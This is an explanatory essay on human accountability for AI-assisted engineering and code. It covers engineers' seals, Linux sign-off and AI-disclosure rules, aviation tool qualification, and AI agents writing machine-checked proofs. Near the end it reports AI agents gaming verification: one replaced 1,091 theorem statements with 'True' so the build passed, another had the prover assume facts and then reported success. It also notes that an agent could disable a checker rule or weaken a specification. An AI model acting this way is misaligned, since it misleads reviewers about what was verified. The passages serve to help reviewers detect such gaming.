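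- have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and use it while the work is in progress as well as at the end
- know the job's scope, limitations and special requirements personally
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they understand them
- accept full responsibility for the work.

Suppose a junior engineer designs a warehouse roof, and the senior engineer who will seal it doesn't see the drawings until they are finished. Even if every number is right, the senior engineer has not directed the work in progress. If the client asks why the beams are eight feet apart and the senior engineer has to ask the junior, they also fail the test on answering questions. The same would be true if an AI tool had drawn the roof.

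Under North Carolina's rule, "the burden for demonstrating responsible charge lies with the licensee", who must keep the records, calculations, drawings and specifications. A missing file counts against the engineer. A defensible review, which is good practice for software teams, is therefore close to a legal duty for engineers in the state.

NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) explains that the 2024 amendment also removed the word "employee" from the rule. The rule now depends on how well the engineer controls the work, regardless of who is on the payroll. This change makes the rule easier to apply to outside contractors and to software.

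### An engineer who checked the report but skimmed the plans

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has an ethics board that publishes opinions on how its code applies to specific facts. These opinions don't bind state licensing boards, but they are a good guide to how experienced engineers reason. The opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer. A client hired Engineer A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

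Engineer A was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review their drafts had retired. So Engineer A used AI software for both jobs without telling the client. Engineer A had no previous experience with the drafting tool.

| | The report | The design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI software produced | A first draft, from the client's information | Preliminary plans, with layouts and specifications |
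| How Engineer A checked it | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied phrasing and edited the wording | Gave it a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client noticed | It was satisfactory, but read as if two people had written it | Dimensions were misaligned, and safety features that local regulations require were missing |

The ethics board answered three questions.

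#### Was it ethical to use AI for the report?

Engineer A knew the subject and checked the AI-generated draft as thoroughly as they would have checked an intern's, so the report remained under their direction and control, as the code requires of anything an engineer signs. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out citations to the technical literature.

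On confidentiality, the board reasoned that uploading the data to an "open-source interface" amounted to putting it in the public domain. This is too broad. Open-source software has code that anyone may read and reuse, and an engineer can run it on an office computer without sending the client's data anywhere. The engineer needs to find out where the data goes and who can see it, since a closed commercial service can expose it as easily as an open one.

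#### Was it ethical to use AI for the design, with a review "at a high level"?

The board did not object to the tool itself. It found Engineer A's conduct unethical because they failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the work. (The facts mention a seal only on the report, but the board's answer assumes one on the plans as well.)

The missing safety features were evidence of a poor review, but under the board's definition of responsible charge, reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. NSPE expects the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion", so Engineer A would probably not have been in responsible charge even if the plans had contained no mistakes.

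The board compared the AI tool to an intern. An engineer should give an intern guidelines and constraints before the work starts, then question the intern's recommendations and accept the result only after understanding it. The board also drew on two older opinions. In 1990 it had allowed engineers to seal documents prepared with computer-aided drafting. In 1998 it had objected when an engineer with no experience of facilities design began offering it after buying a CD-ROM that promised to make design as easy as clicking a mouse. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A was competent, but had let the tool's output replace their own judgement.

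This opinion is hard to follow when AI is used in the simplest way, where the tool produces a complete design and a person then checks it. The tool may finish in two minutes, leaving no work in progress to supervise. An engineer can supervise the work by making the tool stop at set points, for instance after it lists the loads and again after it chooses a layout. Early involvement is part of what a licensed engineer's seal certifies, so it matters even when it saves no time, whereas in software, checking a plan early is worthwhile only when it saves time later.

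#### Did Engineer A have to tell the client?

The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it, just as engineers need not disclose other design software. But in its discussion, the board argued that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. The practical advice is to consider telling clients when AI has played a significant part. Here, that would have spared the client from wondering why the report had two styles.

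### The records North Carolina asks for

In July 2025, the North Carolina board (NCBELS) applied its rule directly to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers must keep responsible charge over every part of the work, use only data they have verified as accurate and complete, and control any changes to those data. They should not use AI to take on projects for which they lack education and experience.

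The most demanding requirement is that the engineer be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". If engineers had to redo every calculation by hand, AI drafting would waste time. In the earlier example of a four-hour calculation, replacing the one-hour check with a full recalculation would raise the total from 2.2 hours to 5.2.

The board's wording is more lenient than that, because it asks that engineers be able to reproduce a result and expects them to do so "if necessary". An engineer who can design a beam may therefore use a quicker independent check for an ordinary one. The guidelines also allow for conventional software, so an engineer could reproduce an AI tool's analysis of a large frame in a standard structural program. An engineer who could not set up that analysis without the AI tool should not seal it.

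The board asks engineers to keep:

- calculations, drawings, and the data that went into and came out of the AI tool
- the processing methods
- their assessments of the tool
- the procedures they used to validate its results.

A firm might assess the tool by testing it on past projects with known answers. Aviation has a formal version of this, called tool qualification. The guidelines set no format or level of detail for the records, so a firm could meet them with a page per calculation or with excessive paperwork. Under the guidelines, the records are meant to support the engineer's claim of responsible charge. A transcript of 200 prompts does little to support that claim if nothing in the file shows which result the engineer checked.

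Newer guidance is substantively the same. Evans (2026), the board's assistant executive director, repeats in the slide deck *Rules of Professional Conduct* that work must be reproducible without AI. Evans adds that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which brings together the state licensing boards, has adopted its own position statement on AI.

According to the slides, people have also used AI to create fraudulent documents, and fraudulent use of engineers' seals is rising nationally, often through freelance websites and with real licence numbers. Evans asks whether engineers will eventually have to use only electronic signatures that a recipient can authenticate. Without such signatures, a careful review record could be attached to a seal that the named engineer never applied.

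### What a Linux developer signs

Linux developers email changes, called patches, to the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each patch ends with a line such as "Signed-off-by: Ana Silva", followed by an email address.

With this line, the signer accepts the *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, a short legal statement, and certifies that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open-source code. Someone who forwards a patch unchanged can rely on the previous person's certification. According to OfflineIMAP's copy of the certificate, the signer also agrees that the record of the contribution, including the sign-off, will be public and kept indefinitely.

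The certificate covers where the code came from and under what licence, so a developer could honestly sign it for a patch that crashes every computer it runs on. Kernel developers rely on separate reviews to find such faults, and record those reviews on their own lines. The patch described in Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, for example, has the author's sign-off, three "Reviewed-by" lines naming other developers, and a second sign-off from Jonathan Corbet. Someone reading it years later can see who vouched for its origin and who reviewed it.

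Linux developers now also have a duty to check code drafted by AI. In the Linux kernel documentation, *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also in the documentation, adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit.

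| | Engineer's seal in North Carolina | Signed-off-by line in Linux |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The signer was in responsible charge of the work | The signer has the right to submit the code |
| Added duty for AI-assisted work | Oversee inputs, work in progress and the result, and be able to reproduce it without AI | Review all the AI-generated code |
| Questions the signer must be able to answer | Why the engineering decisions were made | How the code works, and any comments from reviewers |
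| Usual consequence of failing | Discipline by the licensing board | Rejection of the patch |

The two duties to explain the work are very similar, even though a state agency wrote one and volunteers and company programmers wrote the other. They differ mainly in timing. A Linux developer may let an agent write a whole patch and then study it until they can defend it, but NSPE's definition would not let an engineer design a bridge that way.

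### Why Linux dropped its AI label

The kernel's developers have been less sure how to record that AI helped. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), their policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and took effect with Linux 7.0. Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model's version. In July 2026, Brauner's patch shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), on the grounds that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information.

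The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the label. He argued that many people ignored it and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote on the kernel's mailing list that he wanted to know when someone had used an AI model so that he could review the patch accordingly. Others doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny using AI. One participant pointed out that the label then penalises people who are honest.

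At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the version then in development carried the label, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Kroah-Hartman had by then changed his mind and supported removing it. The documentation no longer mentions the label.

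Contributors are still asked to disclose AI use, despite headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). As Pinchart (2026) pointed out in reply to Layton, the request is in a separate document. Contributors should give reviewers far more information than the label did: which tools they used and for which parts, the prompts or a summary of them, and how they tested the result.

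The weakness is that maintainers reportedly want these details in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, and no longer in the changelog, which stays with the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes this from the news site LWN's report of the summit, objects that when someone finds a terrible defect, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused it.

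The complaint about traceability is fair, but the label was already unreliable for tracing AI use. Suppose AI had helped with half of all changes and contributors had labelled only 10% of all changes. Then 40 of every 90 unlabelled changes, or 44%, would also have involved AI, so an investigator could conclude almost nothing from a missing label. The AI label in the eye-tracking experiment also didn't make reviewers more careful. A record of what the submitter tested would help both the reviewer and the investigator more than a label, provided it stays with the code.

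A patch from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, shows why the project still needs reviewers as well as signers. In October 2026 he posted a change meant to relieve a bottleneck when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. According to press reports that Slashdot collected, other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds and Claude Code had both missed it, though few people could be better qualified than Torvalds to sign for kernel code.

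Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that AI also reviews kernel patches, with several models run on each patch to weed out false findings. The submitter still has a duty to review the code.

### A review record for one beam

The rules from North Carolina and the kernel's developers can be combined in a record short enough to use every day. Suppose an AI tool designs a steel floor beam for an upper storey of an office building. The beam spans 24 feet and carries a strip of floor 8 feet wide. The tool assumes a permanent load of 55 pounds per square foot and a live load (mainly people and furniture) of 50. Each foot of the beam then carries

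(55 + 50) × 8 = 840 pounds.

For a beam resting on a support at each end, the bending effect is greatest in the middle, where it equals load × span² ÷ 8:

840 × 24² ÷ 8 = 60,480 foot-pounds.

The tool chooses a W12×19 and reports a pass. This standard steel section can safely take about 61,600 foot-pounds if the floor holds its top edge in place.

The arithmetic is correct, but the architect's plan shows that this part of the floor is a corridor. The building code requires a live load of 80 for corridors, not 50. This raises the load to 1,080 pounds per foot and the bending effect to 77,760 foot-pounds, 26% more than the section can take.

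An engineer who recalculated the beam from the tool's own list of inputs would have confirmed the wrong answer. The check has to start from the plan and the building code. It takes a few minutes longer, and in this example those minutes find the only mistake. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work | Beam B7, calculation C-07 revision 2, for drawing S-201 revision C |
| Set before drafting | Span, steel grade and a sag limit of 1/360 of the span. Loads to come from plan A-102 and the building code. M. Ortiz, 1 December |
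| Inputs | Plan A-102 revision D, drawing S-201 revision B. Prompts and full output saved with C-07 |
| Tool and version | Beam design assistant 4.2. Correct on 20 past beams, tested 10 November |
| Independent check | Loads taken from A-102 and the code, not from the tool's output. Bending recalculated by hand: 77,760 foot-pounds. Sag under live load: 0.67 inches, limit 0.80. Floor deck holds the top of the beam in place: confirmed on S-201 |
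| Changes made | Live load raised from 50 to 80 (corridor). Beam changed from W12×19 to W14×26, which can take about 100,000 foot-pounds |
| Not checked | End connections: J. Lee to design and check by 9 December. Floor vibration: nobody assigned yet. Do not issue S-201 until both are closed |
| Signer | M. Ortiz, licensed engineer, 3 December. Time spent checking: 35 minutes |

Software can fill in the work, inputs and tool version, which leaves the engineer a few lines to write. Because of NSPE's definition, the second row gives evidence that Ortiz directed the design before the tool began. The file versions let a later reader see whether someone changed the drawing after the check.

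The tool's 20 correct test answers in a row show only that its error rate is probably below about 15% (3 ÷ 20), by the rule used for audits of unreviewed code. That is reason to try the tool, but far too little evidence to skip the check.

The kernel's developers ask for something like the "not checked" row. An AI assistant that can't build or test a fix must say so explicitly, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The row matters more for the beam, because a named person and a date beside "end connections" would have exposed the misunderstanding over the Kansas City walkways before anyone built them.

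North Carolina's rule doesn't allow engineers to use this row to list everything difficult as unchecked and sign anyway, because the person who seals a document accepts full responsibility for the work. The engineer has to close any open item before sealing or have another professional take it on. Two or more professionals can seal the same drawing if a note under each seal states which subject that person is responsible for.

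### Does the signature only assign blame?

A record like this is possible only if Ortiz has 35 minutes for the check. If her firm's AI tools produce 20 beam calculations a day and she has six hours for checking, she can check ten properly, but someone may still expect her to sign all 20.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers. On this view, requiring a human signature on AI work could make things worse. The firm would still get its output and the software company would still be paid, but the public would have someone to blame without being any safer.

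NSPE's ethics case gives this objection some support. The board acknowledged that Engineer A was working "in a compromised manner" without their mentor, but still blamed Engineer A for the whole failure. It did not ask who should have arranged another reviewer.

Personal liability gives engineers some reason to refuse work they can't check, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds. The usual argument is that an engineer who could lose a licence over a wrong beam has a strong reason to send back a calculation they can't follow, and that firms will then have to buy tools whose output engineers can read. But suppose Ortiz would lose a year's work, or 1,800 hours, if she lost her licence, and skipping a check saves her 35 minutes. On self-interest alone, the threat deters her only if an unchecked signature has more than about one chance in 3,100 of leading to the loss of her licence.

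North Carolina's figures suggest that the real chance is usually lower. Evans's slides imply about 48 cases against individual engineers in the 2025 financial year, out of some 34,000 licensed in the state, or one for every 700 engineers, for misconduct of every kind. If each engineer seals 100 documents a year, there is one case for every 70,000 or so sealed documents. The risk to the licence would justify the time spent checking only if signing without checking were more than 20 times as likely to lead to a case as the average signature, and every case ended with the engineer losing the licence. Most engineers check anyway because they don't want to hurt anyone, and they can also be sued. But a firm shouldn't count on fear of the licensing board to keep reviews honest when it gives engineers more work than they can review.

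The Kansas City case supports this too, since Jack Gillum was personally responsible for the walkway connections and still didn't check them. But he was not a moral crumple zone, because he had the authority to have someone check them and didn't use it. Discipline is appropriate when an engineer could have checked and chose not to. If the engineer had no time or couldn't see how the tool reached its answer, the next person to sign will have the same problem even if the engineer is disciplined.

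North Carolina's rule gives engineers some protection. They can't lawfully seal work unless they have the authority to reject it. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator. The rule also binds firms that offer engineering services, and about a tenth of the board's cases in 2025 concerned engineering firms. But it doesn't cover a company that only sells the AI tool, and an engineer who refuses to sign may still lose their job.

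Linux relies much less on liability and makes it easy to refuse a patch. If a contributor can't explain a patch, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review, and the contributor has to make it understandable. Reviewers elsewhere act similarly, even with no licence to lose. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% put off or skip a review when the AI-written description is vague. An engineering firm could let its signers do the same by returning a calculation with one line, such as "source of live load not shown", and could count that as a completed review when it measures their output.

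The firm could also limit scheduled signatures to the number of checks its engineers have time for. The time entry in the review record makes this easy to audit. If Ortiz's records show 20 signatures in six hours, an average of 18 minutes for a check that takes her 35, an investigator will want to know what she left out and who gave her 20 calculations to sign.

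## Aircraft software and machine-checked proofs

Ortiz had to check the beam herself because 20 correct answers on past beams were too few to estimate how often her tool goes wrong. Aviation has formal rules for how much evidence is enough. *Tool qualification* means producing formal evidence that a tool is reliable enough for engineers to use its output without a separate check. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, specifies when a project needs this evidence, and its companion, DO-330, specifies what the evidence must contain. RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe developed both standards jointly.

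### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C sets objectives that a project must meet, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the standard's user group, explains the basic rule. Engineers must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity, unless someone verifies its output independently of the tool. Most projects use an unqualified compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, because they test the compiled software anyway.

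Under this rule, engineers can use an unqualified AI tool to draft code if they give the draft the same reviews and tests as code written by hand. But if an AI tool reviews code and reports no faults, engineers can verify that report only by reviewing the code again. An unqualified AI reviewer can therefore add a check, but it can't replace one that DO-178C requires.

### Criteria and levels

The amount of evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. DO-178C assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. It also sorts tools by three criteria. The software level and the criteria together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5. The levels below come from a briefing by LDRA, which sells testing tools.

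| Criterion | What could go wrong | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool puts an error into the aircraft's software | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool misses an error, and engineers have also used its result to justify skipping another activity | Proof tool that also replaces some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
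| 3 | The tool misses an error in the one thing it checks | Coding-standard checker | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. At TQL-5, engineers can qualify a tool without any records of how its developer built it. They write down what they need it to do and show that it does so in the setting where they will use it.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on which checks its users drop. Suppose a tool proves that a calculation never produces a number too large for the computer to store. Criterion 3 applies if the proof only replaces a manual review for that fault, but criterion 2 applies if the team also cancels its tests with extreme inputs. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, so a tool that removes a layer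 needs stronger evidence. For software at levels A and B, that evidence is a full description of the tool's functions and verification that it performs them.

Qualifying a tool takes time once but saves repeated manual checks. If qualifying a code checker takes 400 hours and the same check takes two hours per module by hand, the team recovers its time after 200 modules. If the vendor replaces the tool after 150 modules and the team has to start again, the tool will have saved less time than the team spent qualifying it. DO-330 reduces this rework by letting a team analyse which parts of the evidence a new version affects, but each project still has to claim the qualification for its own system.

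### Links in both directions

DO-178C also requires traceability in both directions. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code or test back to a requirement. If an AI tool drafts the code for a landing-gear warning, for example, engineers must be able to trace that code to a requirement.

| Requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| R1: sound the warning below 800 feet if the gear is up | Lines 10–18 | 790 feet, gear up: warning. 790 feet, gear down: silence. 810 feet, gear up: silence |
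| R2: tell the crew if the altitude reading is invalid | None | None |
| None | Lines 19–24: mute the warning after 30 seconds | None |

All three tests pass, but the links expose two faults. Following them forwards from R2 shows that the tool left out a required function, and following them back from lines 19–24 shows that it added one nobody asked for. A mute button might be useful, but a warning that silences itself could kill people. The engineers must delete those lines or write a requirement for them. A requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one is called a *derived requirement*, and the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment must consider it.

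Engineers also measure which code runs during the tests. Lines 19–24 wouldn't run in any test shorter than 30 seconds, so the measurement would reveal them even if someone had forgotten to record the links. It would also help catch the error if an AI tool had drafted the links and wrongly attached the mute function to R1. A false link looks the same as a true one in a table, so a reviewer has to open it and compare the two items it connects.

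### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A conventional code generator follows written rules, such as how to turn each block in a diagram into particular lines of code. Pothon explains that qualifying such a tool requires stating all those rules, verifying that they are correct and testing that the tool follows them. A language model has no such rules, because it learned to write code from examples. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes more generally that engineers may be unable to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully through requirements, and that such systems can be sensitive to model updates.

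TQL-5 looks more promising for an AI reviewer because it doesn't require evidence of how the tool works. But its users would still have to specify what the reviewer must do. Specifying that it finds every place where the code departs from its requirements would justify skipping a human review, but current models can't meet that standard. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 caught about half the wrong changes. The model could meet a standard of finding about half the faults, but that wouldn't justify skipping any human review.

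Two practical problems remain even for a narrower task. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so one correct answer in a test doesn't show that the next will be correct. DO-330 also requires an analysis of a tool's known problems at every qualification level. For a coding-standard checker, that analysis can start from the vendor's list of bugs, but no vendor could list the mistakes a language model might make.

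#### Checking an AI draft with a qualified tool

A team can use a qualified tool to check what an unqualified one produces. Pothon describes four things to consider:

- whether the qualified tool covers every objective that applies to the output
- whether the team has set it up correctly
- whether one error could affect both tools, for example through a shared software library
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one.

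For the landing-gear warning, a qualified coding-standard checker would cover only one objective. It can't check whether 800 feet is the right height, so a person still has to compare the code with R1. Interference is a particular concern with AI agents because an agent that can edit the checker's settings might turn off a rule its code breaks. The team should therefore run the checker somewhere the agent can't change it.

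### Where the regulators stand in 2026

Most of the regulators' work on AI concerns systems that operate in aircraft or air traffic control, where the trained model is part of the product. AI-drafted code is easier to fit into existing rules, because the result is ordinary code that people can review and test. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities treats AI tools as DO-178C treats other tools. A tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

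More detailed European rules are still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend them to generative AI later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August. A joint European and US industry standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, is scheduled for publication at the end of 2026, according to slides from a June workshop by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

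In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) keeps existing safety requirements in force and treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible. The FAA has not since issued a specific rule for AI in aircraft software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026 on work that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems. For now, engineers in the United States or Europe who want to use an AI draft have to verify it fully or qualify the tool.

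### A trusted checker for an untrusted author

If people fully verify the work, the review queue stays as long as before. One way to shorten it is for the author to supply a proof that a much simpler program can check.

Avionics researchers tried this before AI agents could write such proofs. Kind 2 is a model checker, a complicated program that searches for ways a design could violate a requirement. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues had Kind 2 produce a certificate of its reasoning, which a separate qualified program then checked. They showed that a project could qualify the certificate checker instead of Kind 2 itself.

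An AI agent can replace Kind 2 as the untrusted author. It writes a program and a proof that the program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small core called the kernel that checks every step of the proof.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program is that its output must be in order. The program takes items one at a time and inserts each in the right place in a new list. The agent's proof might go like this:

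1. An empty list is in order.
2. If a list is in order, inserting one more item in the right place leaves it in order.
3. The output is therefore in order however many items the program has inserted.

The second step needs its own proof, with separate cases for an item that belongs at the start, in the middle or at the end. If the agent omits a case, the kernel rejects the proof. It doesn't matter how the agent found the proof or how many attempts failed first. The proof covers every list, including those that no one would have tried in a test.

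Checking proofs with a kernel also addresses the blind spots that two AI models can share when one reviews the other's work. The kernel applies fixed logical rules, so an argument that could sway a language model's review has no effect on it. Someone still has to trust the kernel, but it is far smaller than a language model and checks every proof in the same way.

### What AI agents have proved

#### Security software at secunet

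The clearest figures on human effort come from secunet, a German security company. For *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify encryption and secure-communication software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. The tool GNATprove breaks each proof into *proof obligations*, individual facts it must establish, such as that a program never reads past the end of a list. When GNATprove can't prove one, it returns an error and the agent tries again.

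GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. About a tenth of these belonged to one module that people had written. The agents completed every module Philipp attempted, though some were prototypes. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 of AI use in total. The supervisor chose between alternatives and reviewed results but wrote no code or proofs.

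For one of the three, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp says supervising the agent took about six hours, while a junior developer needed six weeks for similar work. That is about 40 times less human effort, or 20 times less after counting reviewing and preparing the agent's instructions. This is only one comparison, but even a much smaller saving would be valuable.

"Verified" means two different things here. For a few basic components, such as the AES encryption routines, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right function. For FrodoKEM and all the communication protocols, it showed mainly that the code won't fail while running, for example through an overflow, so the code could still compute wrong answers.

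#### A compiler in six weeks

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. The proof was written in Rocq, an older proof system than Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed AI agents to translate part of it, 149,038 lines of Rocq, into Lean.

The work took about six weeks, and Lean's kernel accepted proofs of all 4,908 recorded obligations. The expert intervened 1,071 times. Nearly 89% of these interventions were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but its developers had to invent the proof, while the agents had an existing one to follow.

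The proof also makes later changes easier to review. In a further experiment, GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours improving the Lean compiler. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, and the kernel confirmed that the correctness theorem still held. A reviewer can concentrate on whether anyone altered the theorem or the definitions it uses, because the kernel has already checked that the new optimisations preserve the program's behaviour.

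#### Success rates on set tasks

In these two projects, the teams chose their own tasks and could keep going until they succeeded. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with fixed specifications, and 90 minutes to write the code and prove it correct in Lean. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. The next best, which used Claude Opus 4.8, finished eight. Stronger models have appeared since the test in August, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

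A project counted as finished only if the agent proved every specification, because the code may violate any that is left unproved. The agents also did better when they built a library of proved facts for the whole project than when they proved each specification separately.

Proving existing code correct has also become faster. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved all 72 of a program-verification library's statements that nobody had yet proved in Lean. It took under two hours, and no statement needed more than one retry.

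### What the sorting specification leaves out

The proof that the output is in order has a serious gap. A program that returns an empty list for every input also meets the specification, because an empty list is in order. The kernel would accept that program's correctness proof too, which would be much shorter.

The table shows how a reviewer could close the gap by looking for a wrong answer that each version still allows.

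| Specification | Input | Wrong output it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | 3, 1, 2 | Empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 3, 1, 2 | 7, 8, 9 |
| It also contains only values from the input | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | 3, 1, 2 | None |

The last version needs two conditions. For any two positions *i* and *j* in the output, with *i* before *j*,

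output[i] ≤ output[j],

and for every value *x*,

number of times *x* occurs in the output = number of times *x* occurs in the input.

The second condition makes the length requirement unnecessary. It also rules out a program that removes duplicates, which would delete one employee's payment if the list held payments and two employees had earned the same amount.

Even this specification may be incomplete for real work. If a payroll program sorts shifts by date, the specification doesn't determine which of two shifts on the same date comes first. The overtime calculation may depend on that order, and only someone who knows how the rest of the program uses the list can tell whether the order matters.

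The condition people are most likely to forget, that the output accounts for all the relevant inputs, is also hard for agents to prove. In the test by Ye and colleagues, specifications of this kind failed most often, 47.1% of the time. An agent that can prove the first condition but not this one has a reason to drop this one if it can edit the specification. Ye and colleagues prevented this by copying only the sections the agent was allowed to edit into a clean version of the project before checking them.

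### Wrong specifications

People who specialise in formal proof make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit the specifications and found 80 of them arguably wrong. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all the findings.

Most of the errors, 48 of the 80, came from translating a correct idea into Lean. The most common was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, the rule "if a shift crosses midnight, the program splits its hours between two days" becomes "every shift crosses midnight, and the program splits its hours between two days". No program can meet that specification, because some shifts end before midnight.

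A specification that is impossible to meet is likely to cause trouble when someone tries to prove a program correct against it, but one that is too weak won't. Sosso and colleagues found that attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half the wrong specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right.

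Comparing two versions of the specification worked better. The agents wrote their own from the plain-English description, without seeing the original, and then tried to prove that the two were equivalent. When they couldn't, the difference often revealed an error. In 13 other cases, both versions were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. The person who wrote the description can then say which reading they meant before anyone writes code. The method fails when both versions contain the same misunderstanding.

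The agents did very well on problems without such defects, and the best one produced a specification, a program and a proof for 151 of 157. The agent itself judged whether each specification was a fair reading of the problem description. For small programs like these, choosing the right specification is now often harder than proving that the program meets it.

#### Agents that weaken the question

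An agent may also change a specification to make it easier to meet. When Wang and colleagues first audited their translation of CompCert, they found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". "True" is trivial to prove, so the software had built without errors. Because the audit came before the main work on proofs, these empty statements did not become the basis for thousands of others.

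Philipp's agent did something similar. When it couldn't prove some facts about an encryption module, it told GNATprove to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would have been too strict, because some code, such as network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person therefore has to review each exclusion.

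#### Reviewing a specification

These failures suggest three checks for a reviewer. The most useful is to try to satisfy the specification with a wrong answer, as in the table for the sorting program. The reviewer should also confirm that at least one correct answer satisfies it, which would expose the "and" mistake. For a rule that begins with "if", the reviewer needs an example where the condition is true, since a rule about shifts longer than 24 hours, for instance, may never apply.

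Software can list the assumptions behind a proof. Wang and colleagues searched 75,348 definitions and theorems and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. This kind of search would catch a fact that an agent had assumed, but not a theorem reduced to "True", which can be proved without assumptions.

Reviewers sometimes need to check the definitions behind a theorem as well as the theorem itself. The main theorem about CompCert takes a few lines, but it relies on definitions of how C programs and processor instructions behave. If one of those is wrong, the theorem doesn't mean what it appears to. Wang and colleagues could compare their definitions with the original CompCert, and both compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs tested at one optimisation setting. A team writing new software has no original to compare against, so it may need to spend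 much longer on the definitions.

To make its review defensible, the team should keep the exact statement it proved, the checker's version and the list of assumptions. It should also record who compared the statement with the original requirement and which wrong answers they tried. From a file that holds only the proof, an investigator can tell that the code met some specification, but not that anyone considered whether it was the right one.

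### Faults that proofs didn't catch

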